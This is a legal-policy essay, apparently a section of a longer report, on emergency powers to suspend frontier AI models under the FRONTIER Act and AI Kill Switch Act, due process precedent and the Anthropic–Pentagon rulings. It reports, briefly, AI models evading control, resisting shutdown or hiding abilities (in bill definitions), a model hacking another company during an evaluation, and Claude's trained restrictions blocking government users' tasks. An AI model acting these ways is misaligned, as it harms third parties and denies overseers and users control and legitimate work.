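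The government did well to act about a day after Jassy's reported warning, and to reopen Mythos 5 to trusted partners before restoring public access to Fable 5. The restrictions ended sooner than many emergency suspensions in older fields such as aviation, where a pilot's appeal to the NTSB can alone take 60 days. An emergency power for AI should let the government impose and lift restrictions just as quickly.

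### The FRONTIER Act's test

All four members of Congress who questioned Lutnick wanted to know what standard he had applied, whether the developer had been able to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month. Section 8 of the bill would require an answer to each question.

Section 8 of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model, but only after finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers every company that has trained or started training a frontier model, whatever its revenue, and does not depend on a licence.

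A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count. The model must also do one of these things:

- give someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
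- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Under a literal reading, the secretary could suspend a model today if it already creates a material risk of an attack two years from now, because only the risk has to be imminent. That reading suits AI, because a danger may be impossible to undo once the weights have spread, but it also makes "imminent" a weaker limit than it seems.

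In an emergency, section 8 allows the secretary to begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. A final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. But section 8 does not require the secretary to publish methods, so a secretary who published none could avoid the assessment.

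### Notice and contents

Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The secretary can skip these steps only if the danger is too imminent, and must then explain that judgment in writing when serving the order. The secretary must still give the developer a prompt chance to fix the problem afterwards. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so a secretary could give 90 minutes and claim to have complied.

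Both kinds of order must:

- name the developer and the models;
- describe with "reasonable particularity" what creates the risk;
- give the basis for the order, which can be preliminary at the provisional stage;
- set out the restrictions and a timetable for obeying them;
- state the criteria for lifting the order;
- describe any repair that could remove the danger.

An order can be limited to certain people, uses or ways of accessing the model, and it can depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. For example, the secretary could forbid a developer to offer a model's hacking abilities to the public unless a specified classifier is running. The developer could then end the restriction by installing the classifier, without waiting for an official's approval.

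Section 8 requires the secretary to lift any part of an order if lifting that part would not create an imminent catastrophic risk. This comes close to requiring the narrowest restriction that would work, though the section does not expressly say so. For example, the developer of a model suspended for its dangerous hacking abilities could ask to offer it again for translation or medical research, and the secretary would need to show why those uses were dangerous too.

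Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers altered versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs or weights. Without this rule, a developer could make a small change to a suspended model and release it under another name.

### The calendar

A provisional order takes effect on the day the secretary serves it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold the hearing and rule within 30 days of receiving the request. The order lapses seven days after the ruling or 45 days after service, whichever comes first, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order.

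A developer that asks on day 1 should therefore have a ruling by day 31. The restriction ends if the secretary has not issued a final order by day 38. The table assumes the secretary rules on the last permitted day.

| | Request on day 1 | Request on day 10 | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling due | Day 31 | Day 40 | None |
| First chance for a final order | After the ruling on day 31 | After the ruling on day 40 | Day 11 |
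| Provisional order lapses without a final order | Day 38 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Latest end of the first final order, if not renewed | Day 128 | Day 135 | Day 135 |

Asking early shortens the provisional order only if the developer asks by day 7. If it asks later, the seven days after the latest permitted ruling would end on day 45 or later, so the 45-day limit applies.

The bill gives the secretary a small reason to rule late. If a developer requests a hearing on day 1 and the secretary misses the day 31 deadline to rule, the seven-day countdown does not start and the provisional order can run until day 45. The secretary cannot prolong the suspension further by delaying. Once a developer has requested a hearing, the secretary must rule before issuing a final order, and must issue it while the provisional order is still in force. The secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the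 same facts.

A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding on current facts for each renewal. A suspension could therefore last for years, but it ends if officials do nothing, which protects the developer better than an order that stays in force until someone ends it.

A developer under either kind of order can apply to have it lifted, which is quicker than a hearing because the secretary must answer within 14 days. A developer that has already repaired its model would probably do this first. If the secretary refuses, a second application is guaranteed full consideration only if it presents new facts, so applying before the repair is finished would be a mistake.

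### The power in the AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would instead give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The department could order a developer to stop running a model, block particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the model down. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, a limit that section 8 doesn't state.

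The department could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A model causes such an incident if it interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage also counts. These figures are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the harm must already have happened, whereas section 8 allows the secretary to act on a prediction.

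Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. This exception makes sense for laboratory exercises, because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in order to study it. But in July an OpenAI model hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said the incident occurred during an internal evaluation, Roll Call reported, so in a case like this the developer's lawyers could argue that the exception applied. The department would reply that the test stopped being structured once the model was inside another company's systems. Congress could settle the point by saying so in the bill.

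The developer would get much less protection than under section 8. The department need not give notice or written reasons, and an order has no end date. The developer has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and should get an answer within five days, far sooner than a ruling under section 8. But if the department doesn't answer, the request counts as refused, so an overworked or unwilling official could reject it by ignoring it. The developer would then have to go to court.

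Lieu's bill is more practical in other ways. A developer that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, which investigators will need, and must tell users, as far as it can, how the order affects them. When the department writes its rules on shutdown capability, it must also consider ways to move essential services to a backup system or an earlier model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no such provisions for customers. In August, Lieu was still calling on Congress to pass his bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

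### The June case under section 8

If section 8 had been law on 12 June, Lutnick could have served a provisional order that day, but only after deciding that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon points towards the right category. It would have been harder to connect a jailbreak that had exposed a few minor flaws to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

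Anthropic's reply that other models could do the same would have led to an argument over the bill's wording. The weapons part of the test covers only help that is "not publicly available", and anyone could already get similar help from GPT-5.5. But another clause excludes publicly accessible information only if it is available outside general-purpose AI models. This suggests that Congress would not want a developer to defend one dangerous model by pointing to another. Anthropic would have been safer relying on its claim that people already knew about the flaws.

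Whether the government gave proper notice depends on whose account is right. By Sacks's account, Anthropic had a chance to fix the jailbreak and turned it down, while the company's source says it had 90 minutes to deal with a threat that nobody had described. Section 8 would at least have required Lutnick to state in writing that evening the danger, the repair he wanted and the criteria for lifting the order. Anthropic would then have known whether it needed a better classifier, a different list of partners or both.

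The order could also have matched the danger more closely. Export law made Lutnick's restriction depend on nationality, but an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Under section 8, Lutnick could have restricted only the public's use of Fable 5 for security work. That would not have affected lawyers, teachers or Anthropic's own engineers, and Legion's Canadian programmers could have kept working.

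The bill might not have brought the models back sooner. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, Lutnick's ruling would have been due by 13 July, and the provisional order would have lapsed by 20 July unless he had issued a final one. The actual order ended on 30 June. Anthropic could have had an answer that early by applying to lift the order, but only if it had applied by 16 June, and its new classifier may not have been finished by then.

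Section 8 would have weakened the government's bargaining position more than it would have changed the timetable. Lutnick would have had to lift the order once the danger had passed, even if Anthropic had promised nothing about future models. He would have had to send Congress a copy of the order within three days, by 15 June. The public might still have had to rely on Bloomberg's reporting, because the bill requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

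Lutnick might have been able to avoid these requirements by sending the same export letter. The bill makes section 8 the only way the government can restrict a developer's model wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But his letter cited laws about military intelligence, so Anthropic would have had to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The clause also leaves lesser dangers to other laws, so a secretary who thought a model was harmful but not potentially catastrophic could still try a private letter, without giving the reasons or meeting the deadlines that section 8 requires.

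## Giving the developer a hearing

A developer must still get a hearing after an emergency suspension. Congress can choose the timetable, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would, but it cannot give a licence holder less than the Constitution requires. The Supreme Court set that minimum in the 1970s and 1980s, in cases brought by a clergyman, a truck driver, a racehorse trainer and a banker, among others. They had fewer resources than a frontier developer, but a court would start from their cases if such a company lost its licence.

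### The Supreme Court's cases

*Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended the licence of any uninsured driver who had an accident and could not deposit enough money to cover the damages claimed. Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities. A girl had ridden her bicycle into his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. The state gave him a hearing but refused to consider whether the accident was his fault. The US Supreme Court held that people may come to need a licence to earn their living, so a state cannot take one away without due process. Because Georgia's law spared drivers who turned out not to be liable, the state had to determine, before suspending Bell's licence, whether there was a reasonable possibility that a court would find him liable.

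*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned disability benefits, but courts now apply its test to licences too. Officials stopped George Eldridge's payments after reading reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. He could reply in writing beforehand and have a full hearing later, but he wanted the full hearing first. The Court said that judges should weigh three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
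- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, even though people in his position often waited more than a year for a final decision. His claim depended mainly on written medical reports, and he would receive retroactive payments if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on and the disputes often depended on whether someone was telling the truth.

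The next year, in *Dixon v. Love*, the Court let Illinois revoke the licence of a truck driver, Love, without a prior hearing. His traffic convictions had led to a third suspension within ten years, at which point the state's rules called for revocation. Love did not dispute the convictions but wanted to appear in person to ask for leniency. Since he could already have contested each charge in court, another hearing was unlikely to uncover a mistake, and the state had good reason to get dangerous drivers off the road quickly.

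The Court decided two cases on the same day in June 1979, with opposite results. In *Mackey v. Montrym*, Massachusetts had suspended a driver's licence for 90 days because he refused a breath test after a collision. He said he had asked to take it about 20 minutes later, after speaking to his lawyer. The Court upheld the suspension by five votes to four, relying on the officer's sworn report and on the driver's right to a hearing on the day he handed in his licence.

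In *Barry v. Barchi*, New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Court agreed that the test justified suspending him before a hearing. But the law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing after the suspension began, and officials could take up to 30 days after the hearing to decide. He would probably have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it, and the state gave no good reason for the delay. The Court held that the lack of a prompt hearing violated due process.

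*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) involved a job rather than a licence. The FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, suspended the president of a small Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of asking and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted this wait of up to 90 days, mainly because the grand jury, which was independent of the FDIC, had already found probable cause. It said the acceptable delay depends on how much the delay hurts the person, why the government needs it, and how likely it is that the first decision was wrong.

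### What a suspended developer could expect

These cases suggest that an authority could act before a hearing when the ground for acting is easy to verify. If a developer has missed a filing deadline or locked out an inspector, the authority is in much the same position as Illinois or Massachusetts. A disputed claim that a model can help attackers is harder to verify, and the authority would need something more reliable than its own first impression. A licensed verifier's written finding might serve the same purpose as the indictment in *Mallen*, because it would come from outside the authority.

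The deadline for a later hearing should depend on the developer's losses. Section 8 allows 30 days from a request to a ruling, a third of the wait in *Mallen*. But if an order stopped all of Anthropic's models, the company could lose about $5.5 billion in revenue in those 30 days, at its rate for the third quarter of 2026. Congress could reduce the risk of a successful challenge by adding a quick check on whether there is an emergency, like the five-day review for pilots. The AI Kill Switch Act's rule that silence counts as a refusal would be hard to defend after *Barchi*, unless a court could hear the developer almost immediately.

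Winning the hearing would not make up for all the developer's losses. Eldridge could recover his missed disability payments, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not let a company claim money damages for sales it lost under a mistaken order. Customers who moved to a competitor may not come back either.

The strength of a developer's claim to a hearing also depends on the grounds Congress sets for withdrawing a licence. Barchi had a protected interest because New York could suspend trainers only for fault. If a statute let officials withdraw a licence whenever they liked, the developer would have a weaker claim. A foreign developer with no presence in the United States might have no constitutional claim.

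Article 94 of the European Union's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Authorities must state their exact grounds and tell the developer how to challenge the decision. They must normally give it at least 10 working days to answer before they act. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and then promptly review the measure. The minimum of 10 working days is firmer than anything in the American cases, but "as soon as possible" sets no fixed limit on the length of an urgent suspension. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond.

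### The two rulings on Anthropic

In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in two designations under separate statutes. These were procurement bars rather than licence suspensions, since Anthropic needed no permission to train or sell its models, and it kept serving other customers. One designation covered only the department's own purchases (Mayer Brown, 2026). The dispute still matters for licensing because two courts had to decide whether the government could exclude a frontier developer before giving it a hearing, and they reached opposite answers within a month.

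Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled first, on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that three government actions against Anthropic violated due process and also punished the company for its speech. On 27 February, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed in early March under section 3252 of title 10, a law about sabotage of national security systems.

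Anthropic had no licence, so it first had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and removed its right to compete for federal work, a combination that courts call "stigma-plus". A licensed developer could skip this step, because the Constitution already protects licences under *Bell* and *Barchi*.

Lin held that warning Anthropic about the designation in advance was not enough. On 24 February, Hegseth had told the company to accept all lawful uses of its models by 5 p.m. on the 27th or be designated. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but it learned the government's factual case for the designation only after it sued.

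That case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. His main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter its Claude models in the middle of a military operation. According to evidence the government did not dispute, Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Lin thought the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked.

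She also found no urgency. The Pentagon controlled when it would install new models, so concerns about them could wait for a hearing. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The government argued that Anthropic could seek reconsideration within 30 days or go to court. Lin replied that later remedies are enough only when the government has a strong reason to act first, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it. Without such a reason, the government must first give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply. She relied partly on *Hesai*, a ruling from nine days earlier in which the federal appeals court in Washington applied that rule to a company labelled a "Chinese military company".

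The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against Anthropic on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law normally requires an agency to give notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion. The agency can delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must provide them as soon as practicable afterwards.

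Writing for a 2-1 majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process because it promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest them. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March and the formal determination on 19 March. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented only on the meaning of "supply chain risk", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic.

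### Why the rulings differ

The statutes are part of the explanation. Section 3252 contains no procedure for warning the supplier, whereas the 2018 Act expressly allows notice to come later in urgent cases. An agency can follow a statute and still violate the Constitution, as Lin pointed out, but a court may accept a delay more readily if Congress has planned for it and required a hearing soon afterwards.

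Anthropic also had more to lose in San Francisco, where it estimated that the three actions would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The appeals court was reviewing an exclusion from one department's supply chain. When it refused in April to put that exclusion on hold, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The judges weighed that harm against the danger of courts managing how the military gets its AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order.

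The judges also focused on different risks. Lin asked whether Anthropic could sabotage a model after delivering it. Katsas was concerned with the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. Anthropic admitted that it trains in such restrictions, so if the risk was the one Katsas described, there would have been less to correct at an earlier hearing.

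Urgency is the hardest point to reconcile. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court the Pentagon had to act quickly. But the Pentagon had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. It may have needed that time to replace the model, but it could surely have spent a few days of it hearing the company. Lin's reasoning is more convincing here, but the appeals court's ruling carries more weight as precedent, and a government defending an emergency suspension would rely on it.

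Both cases may continue. The government appealed in April against an earlier injunction in the San Francisco case. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Much of the criticism of the D.C. Circuit's ruling is about the statute's wording. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Anthropic could therefore win a rehearing on the definition without getting a clear answer on when the Pentagon owed it a hearing.

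### Weighing the cost of waiting

An authority might want to suspend a model before a hearing if waiting is expected to do more harm than the suspension. Let *q* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *r* the chance on any day that a dangerous model causes a disaster, *H* the harm from that disaster, and *C* the harm from each day of suspension. The expected harm from each day of waiting is *q* × *r* × *H*, so suspending first is better if that is greater than *C*.

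Suppose *r* is 1% and *C* is $5 million. The table shows how sure the authority must be that the model is dangerous.

| Cost of the disaster (*H*) | Suspending first pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 100%, so never |
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | 5% |
| $50 billion | 1% |

If the possible disaster would cost $50 billion, an authority that thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous should suspend it. The expected loss from waiting is $10 million a day, while the suspension costs $5 million a day. But if the estimate is right, 98 out of 100 such suspensions will be of harmless models, and the developer of each one will lose $150 million during a 30-day wait for a ruling. An authority that suspends models at such a low threshold therefore has a strong reason to hold hearings quickly.

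The calculation includes only the developer's losses. If customers lose another $20 million a day, the threshold for the $50 billion disaster rises from 1% to 5%. The calculation also compares only full suspension with no action, although blocking one dangerous use might remove most of the risk at a fraction of the cost. And it holds only if a suspension would prevent the disaster, which it may not if someone has already copied the weights.

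A bigger problem is that nobody knows *q*, *r* or *H*. An official who wanted to suspend a model could always justify it by imagining a worse disaster. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the model is dangerous would be enough. The official also has good reason to err towards suspension, because they don't pay *C* and may take the blame if a disaster happens.

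Courts do not apply *Mathews* this way. The Supreme Court gave its three factors no weights and no common unit, and a judge cannot readily put a dollar value on a company's reputation or on national security. Courts also use *Mathews* to decide whether an extra safeguard, such as an earlier hearing, would prevent enough mistakes across similar cases to justify the burden, whereas the sum is meant to decide whether to suspend this model today. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted an earlier ruling that judges cannot balance strong competing interests "in the abstract". She examined what officials had done, what they had misunderstood and how easily Anthropic could have corrected them. A judge reviewing an AI suspension could do the same without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe.

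### Burden of proof

A licensing law should state who has to prove what. In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, whoever proposes an order normally has the burden of proof. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the usual standard of proof in such hearings is that a fact is more likely than not to be true. Under these rules, an authority that wanted to suspend a licence would have to prove its case instead of requiring the developer to prove that its model was safe.

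This is less demanding than it sounds, because the authority only has to prove a risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the risk need only be foreseeable and material, so the commerce secretary could accept that a disaster was unlikely and still meet the test. In the invented example, the secretary might need to show that there is, more likely than not, a 2% chance of danger, and then argue that 2% is enough to be material. Congress could reduce such disputes by stating roughly how large a risk must be to count as material.

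The longer a suspension lasts, the more proof it should require. The FRONTIER Act follows this principle to some extent by requiring more proof for a final order than for a provisional one. It also requires the secretary to justify each renewal afresh. Without this requirement, a developer might have to prove that its model had become safe, which could be impossible if nobody knew how to test for every danger.

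The developer should still have to hand over evidence. It has the weights, the usage records and the staff who built the model, so an authority with the full burden of proof could lose simply because the developer kept quiet. The law could let the authority assume the worst about any test result or record the developer refused to produce. Massachusetts went further with drivers and made refusing the breath test itself a ground for suspending their licences.

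Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that approved an unsafe model bears the burden of proving its defence, which is that it recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them. The verifier can prove what it reported from its own files. To prove why the safeguards failed, it may need records from the developer, which has an incentive to blame the verifier. A fair hearing would have to let the verifier demand those records.

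The bill's standard for acceptable safeguards would complicate such a hearing, because they must be good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier and the officials could therefore agree about a model's hacking abilities and still disagree about the value of its medical research. The bill requires procedures for forming expert panels to advise on revoking verifiers' licences. These panels would help with technical questions, but a verifier should see their advice before losing its licence because of it.

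### The file and secret evidence

A developer needs to see the case against it in order to answer it. In *Ralls* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy training site in Oregon, on national security grounds. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should first have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond. For a suspended model, that evidence would include the test report and any outside warning that prompted the order, such as Amazon's in June 2026.

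The government will sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence secret. *Al Haramain* (2012) concerned an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. The Ninth Circuit appeals court allowed officials to use classified evidence but held that they should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for instance by giving the charity an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance.

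Those measures should work at least as well for large AI developers. The Pentagon had already given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. If the evidence came from a spy inside a foreign company, the authority might refuse to identify the source even to cleared lawyers, but could still name the customer it was worried about. The D.C. Circuit has left open whether an agency may rely critically on classified evidence the other side never sees. Congress should address that question before an AI authority faces it in an emergency.

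Many AI cases will involve information that is dangerous to publish but safe to show the developer, such as the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The developer needs these prompts to check the claim and repair the fault, so the authority should disclose them under an order that bars their release to anyone else. Officials should also have to explain why each withheld document is secret. In the San Francisco case, the government argued that section 3252 lets it limit disclosure, but then put its whole record on the court's public docket.

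### Disputed test results

AI models can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in the set-up can change the result of a test. The authority should therefore disclose which version of the model it tested, the prompts and settings, how many attempts it made and how it counted a success. It should also keep the failed attempts, because a single alarming answer is much stronger evidence if it came on the second attempt than on the ten-thousandth.

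The developer and the authority could agree on a test result and still disagree about what it means. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. The developer calls it highly effective. The authority replies that an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Whether the model is safe enough then depends on facts outside the test, such as how quickly the developer closes suspicious accounts and whether one success would be enough to do serious damage.

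Testing that finds no successful attacks can also mislead. If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. A developer that wanted to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, and those would still cover only the kinds of attack it had thought to try.

The hearing officer could ask both sides to agree on a new test and rerun it on the same version of the model, with observers from each side present. This may take only a few days and would be more useful than having two sets of experts criticise each other's reports. If the dispute is purely technical, written evidence and a joint test may be enough, as medical reports were for Eldridge. But if managers are accused of hiding a dangerous result, the case depends on who knew what and whether they are telling the truth.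 The developer should be able to question the witnesses against it in person, even if the model stays offline while the authority arranges the hearing.

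## Choosing who decides

A hearing protects a developer only if the person who rules on it has an open mind and is free to disagree with the government. Congress could give the decision to a cabinet secretary (elsewhere, a minister), a regulator with its own expert staff, a tribunal separate from the investigators, or a court. Older licensing fields use all four, so there is no single precedent to follow.

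### Ministers, regulators, tribunals and courts

A minister can act fastest. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had two Anthropic models offline about a day after a warning reportedly reached the White House. A minister can also read whatever the intelligence agencies know. But few ministers could judge a jailbreak themselves, and all of them belong to a government with political allies and opponents. Company bosses can also reach them, and the June warning reportedly came from Amazon's chief executive.

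A regulator can employ people who test models all year and would notice when a result looked odd. Its weakness is that it would be close to the industry. Few companies build frontier models, so many of its best testers would have worked for one of them or would hope to.

A tribunal hears both sides and can include engineers as well as lawyers. It can also be quick. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, reviews emergency determinations in aviation cases within five days. But the board regularly hears pilots' appeals, while a tribunal for frontier developers might go a year without a case, which would make it hard to build up experience.

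Federal judges serve for life and often read classified evidence in private. An ordinary lawsuit takes months, but a judge can issue a temporary order within hours. Most judges know little about AI, so they would depend on the two sides' experts or on a neutral expert the court appoints.

| Decider | Speed | Technical skill | Independence from politics | Independence from industry | Handling of secrets |
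|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Hours | Borrowed from officials | Weak | Open to lobbying | Strong |
| Regulator | Days | Strong | Depends on who can dismiss its heads | At risk, with so few companies | Good, with cleared staff |
| Tribunal | Days to weeks | Good, if experts sit on it | Depends on who can dismiss its members | Fairly good | Good, with cleared members |
| Court | Hours for a temporary order, months for a full case | Weak without a neutral expert | Strong | Strong | Good |

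For a first suspension, speed and access to secrets matter most, which favours a minister or a regulator. The case for a judge is stronger for revocation, because the authority can already have suspended the licence and the public loses little if the judge takes three months to decide. This removes the minister's main advantage, speed, while a mistaken revocation harms the developer far more than a mistaken suspension.

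### The commerce secretary under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the commerce secretary decide whether to issue, renew or lift an emergency order. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary appoints, but does not need that official's agreement. If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary can choose the hearing officer, and the bill does not require that officer to come from outside the department.

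At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in the federal rules on suspending government contractors it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than showing that something is more likely than not. But the secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order, and the bill makes no exception for classified material. A secretary who relied on a spy's report would have to share it or argue that Congress could not have intended to require this.

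No court can review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. The only exception is a claim that section 8, or the secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether the exception covers a developer who accepts that the law is valid but accuses the secretary of using it to punish criticism. A judge might hear the claim anyway, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court.

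Courts can review a provisional order on ordinary grounds only if the secretary issues a final order. A provisional order can last up to 45 days, though Lutnick's June order lasted 18. A secretary with weak evidence could therefore keep a model offline for more than a month, then let the order lapse and avoid that review.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days of the filing. If the final order comes on day 31, as in the earlier calendar, and the developer sues the same day, the court should set a timetable by day 41. The order stays in force during the case unless the court pauses it.

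The court can overturn the order only if it finds the order arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, not simply because it would have decided differently. Judges can normally pause an order if the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm by waiting. Section 8 of the bill instead applies the same test to a pause as to overturning the order, so the developer would seemingly have to prove its whole case before getting a pause.

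The bill also makes section 8 the only way to impose restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. This binds even the president, and no other law would count as permission unless it mentioned section 8. A restriction imposed another way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. If Lutnick sent another export letter on those grounds, he might have to defend it in court within days, whereas an order under section 8 could keep him out of court for weeks. This difference should encourage secretaries to use section 8, but the bill could keep that incentive and still let a court review a provisional order after a week or two.

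### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a judge of the federal district court in Washington, and no other department or official could suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

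The draft uses the FRONTIER Act's figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, reported that the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The larger difference is in the judge's role. Under Anthropic's draft, Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who check the company's models. If experts disagreed about whether a jailbreak could lead to a serious attack, and the evidence was evenly balanced, the government would probably lose under Anthropic's draft. The secretary's order would probably survive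 under the FRONTIER Act, because a reasonable official could have made it.

The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would surely consider that harm without being told to, but a developer's lawyers could use the omission to argue against blocking the model.

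Commerce might also struggle to gather evidence. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. They would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source inside it. Commerce could then lose in court because the evaluator had not looked hard enough.

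Hashim concludes that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That seems right in practice, since Lutnick did not need a judge in June. The legal comparison is closer, because his blanket order had a doubtful legal basis, while the draft would give the government a clear but narrow power. Hashim also notes that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

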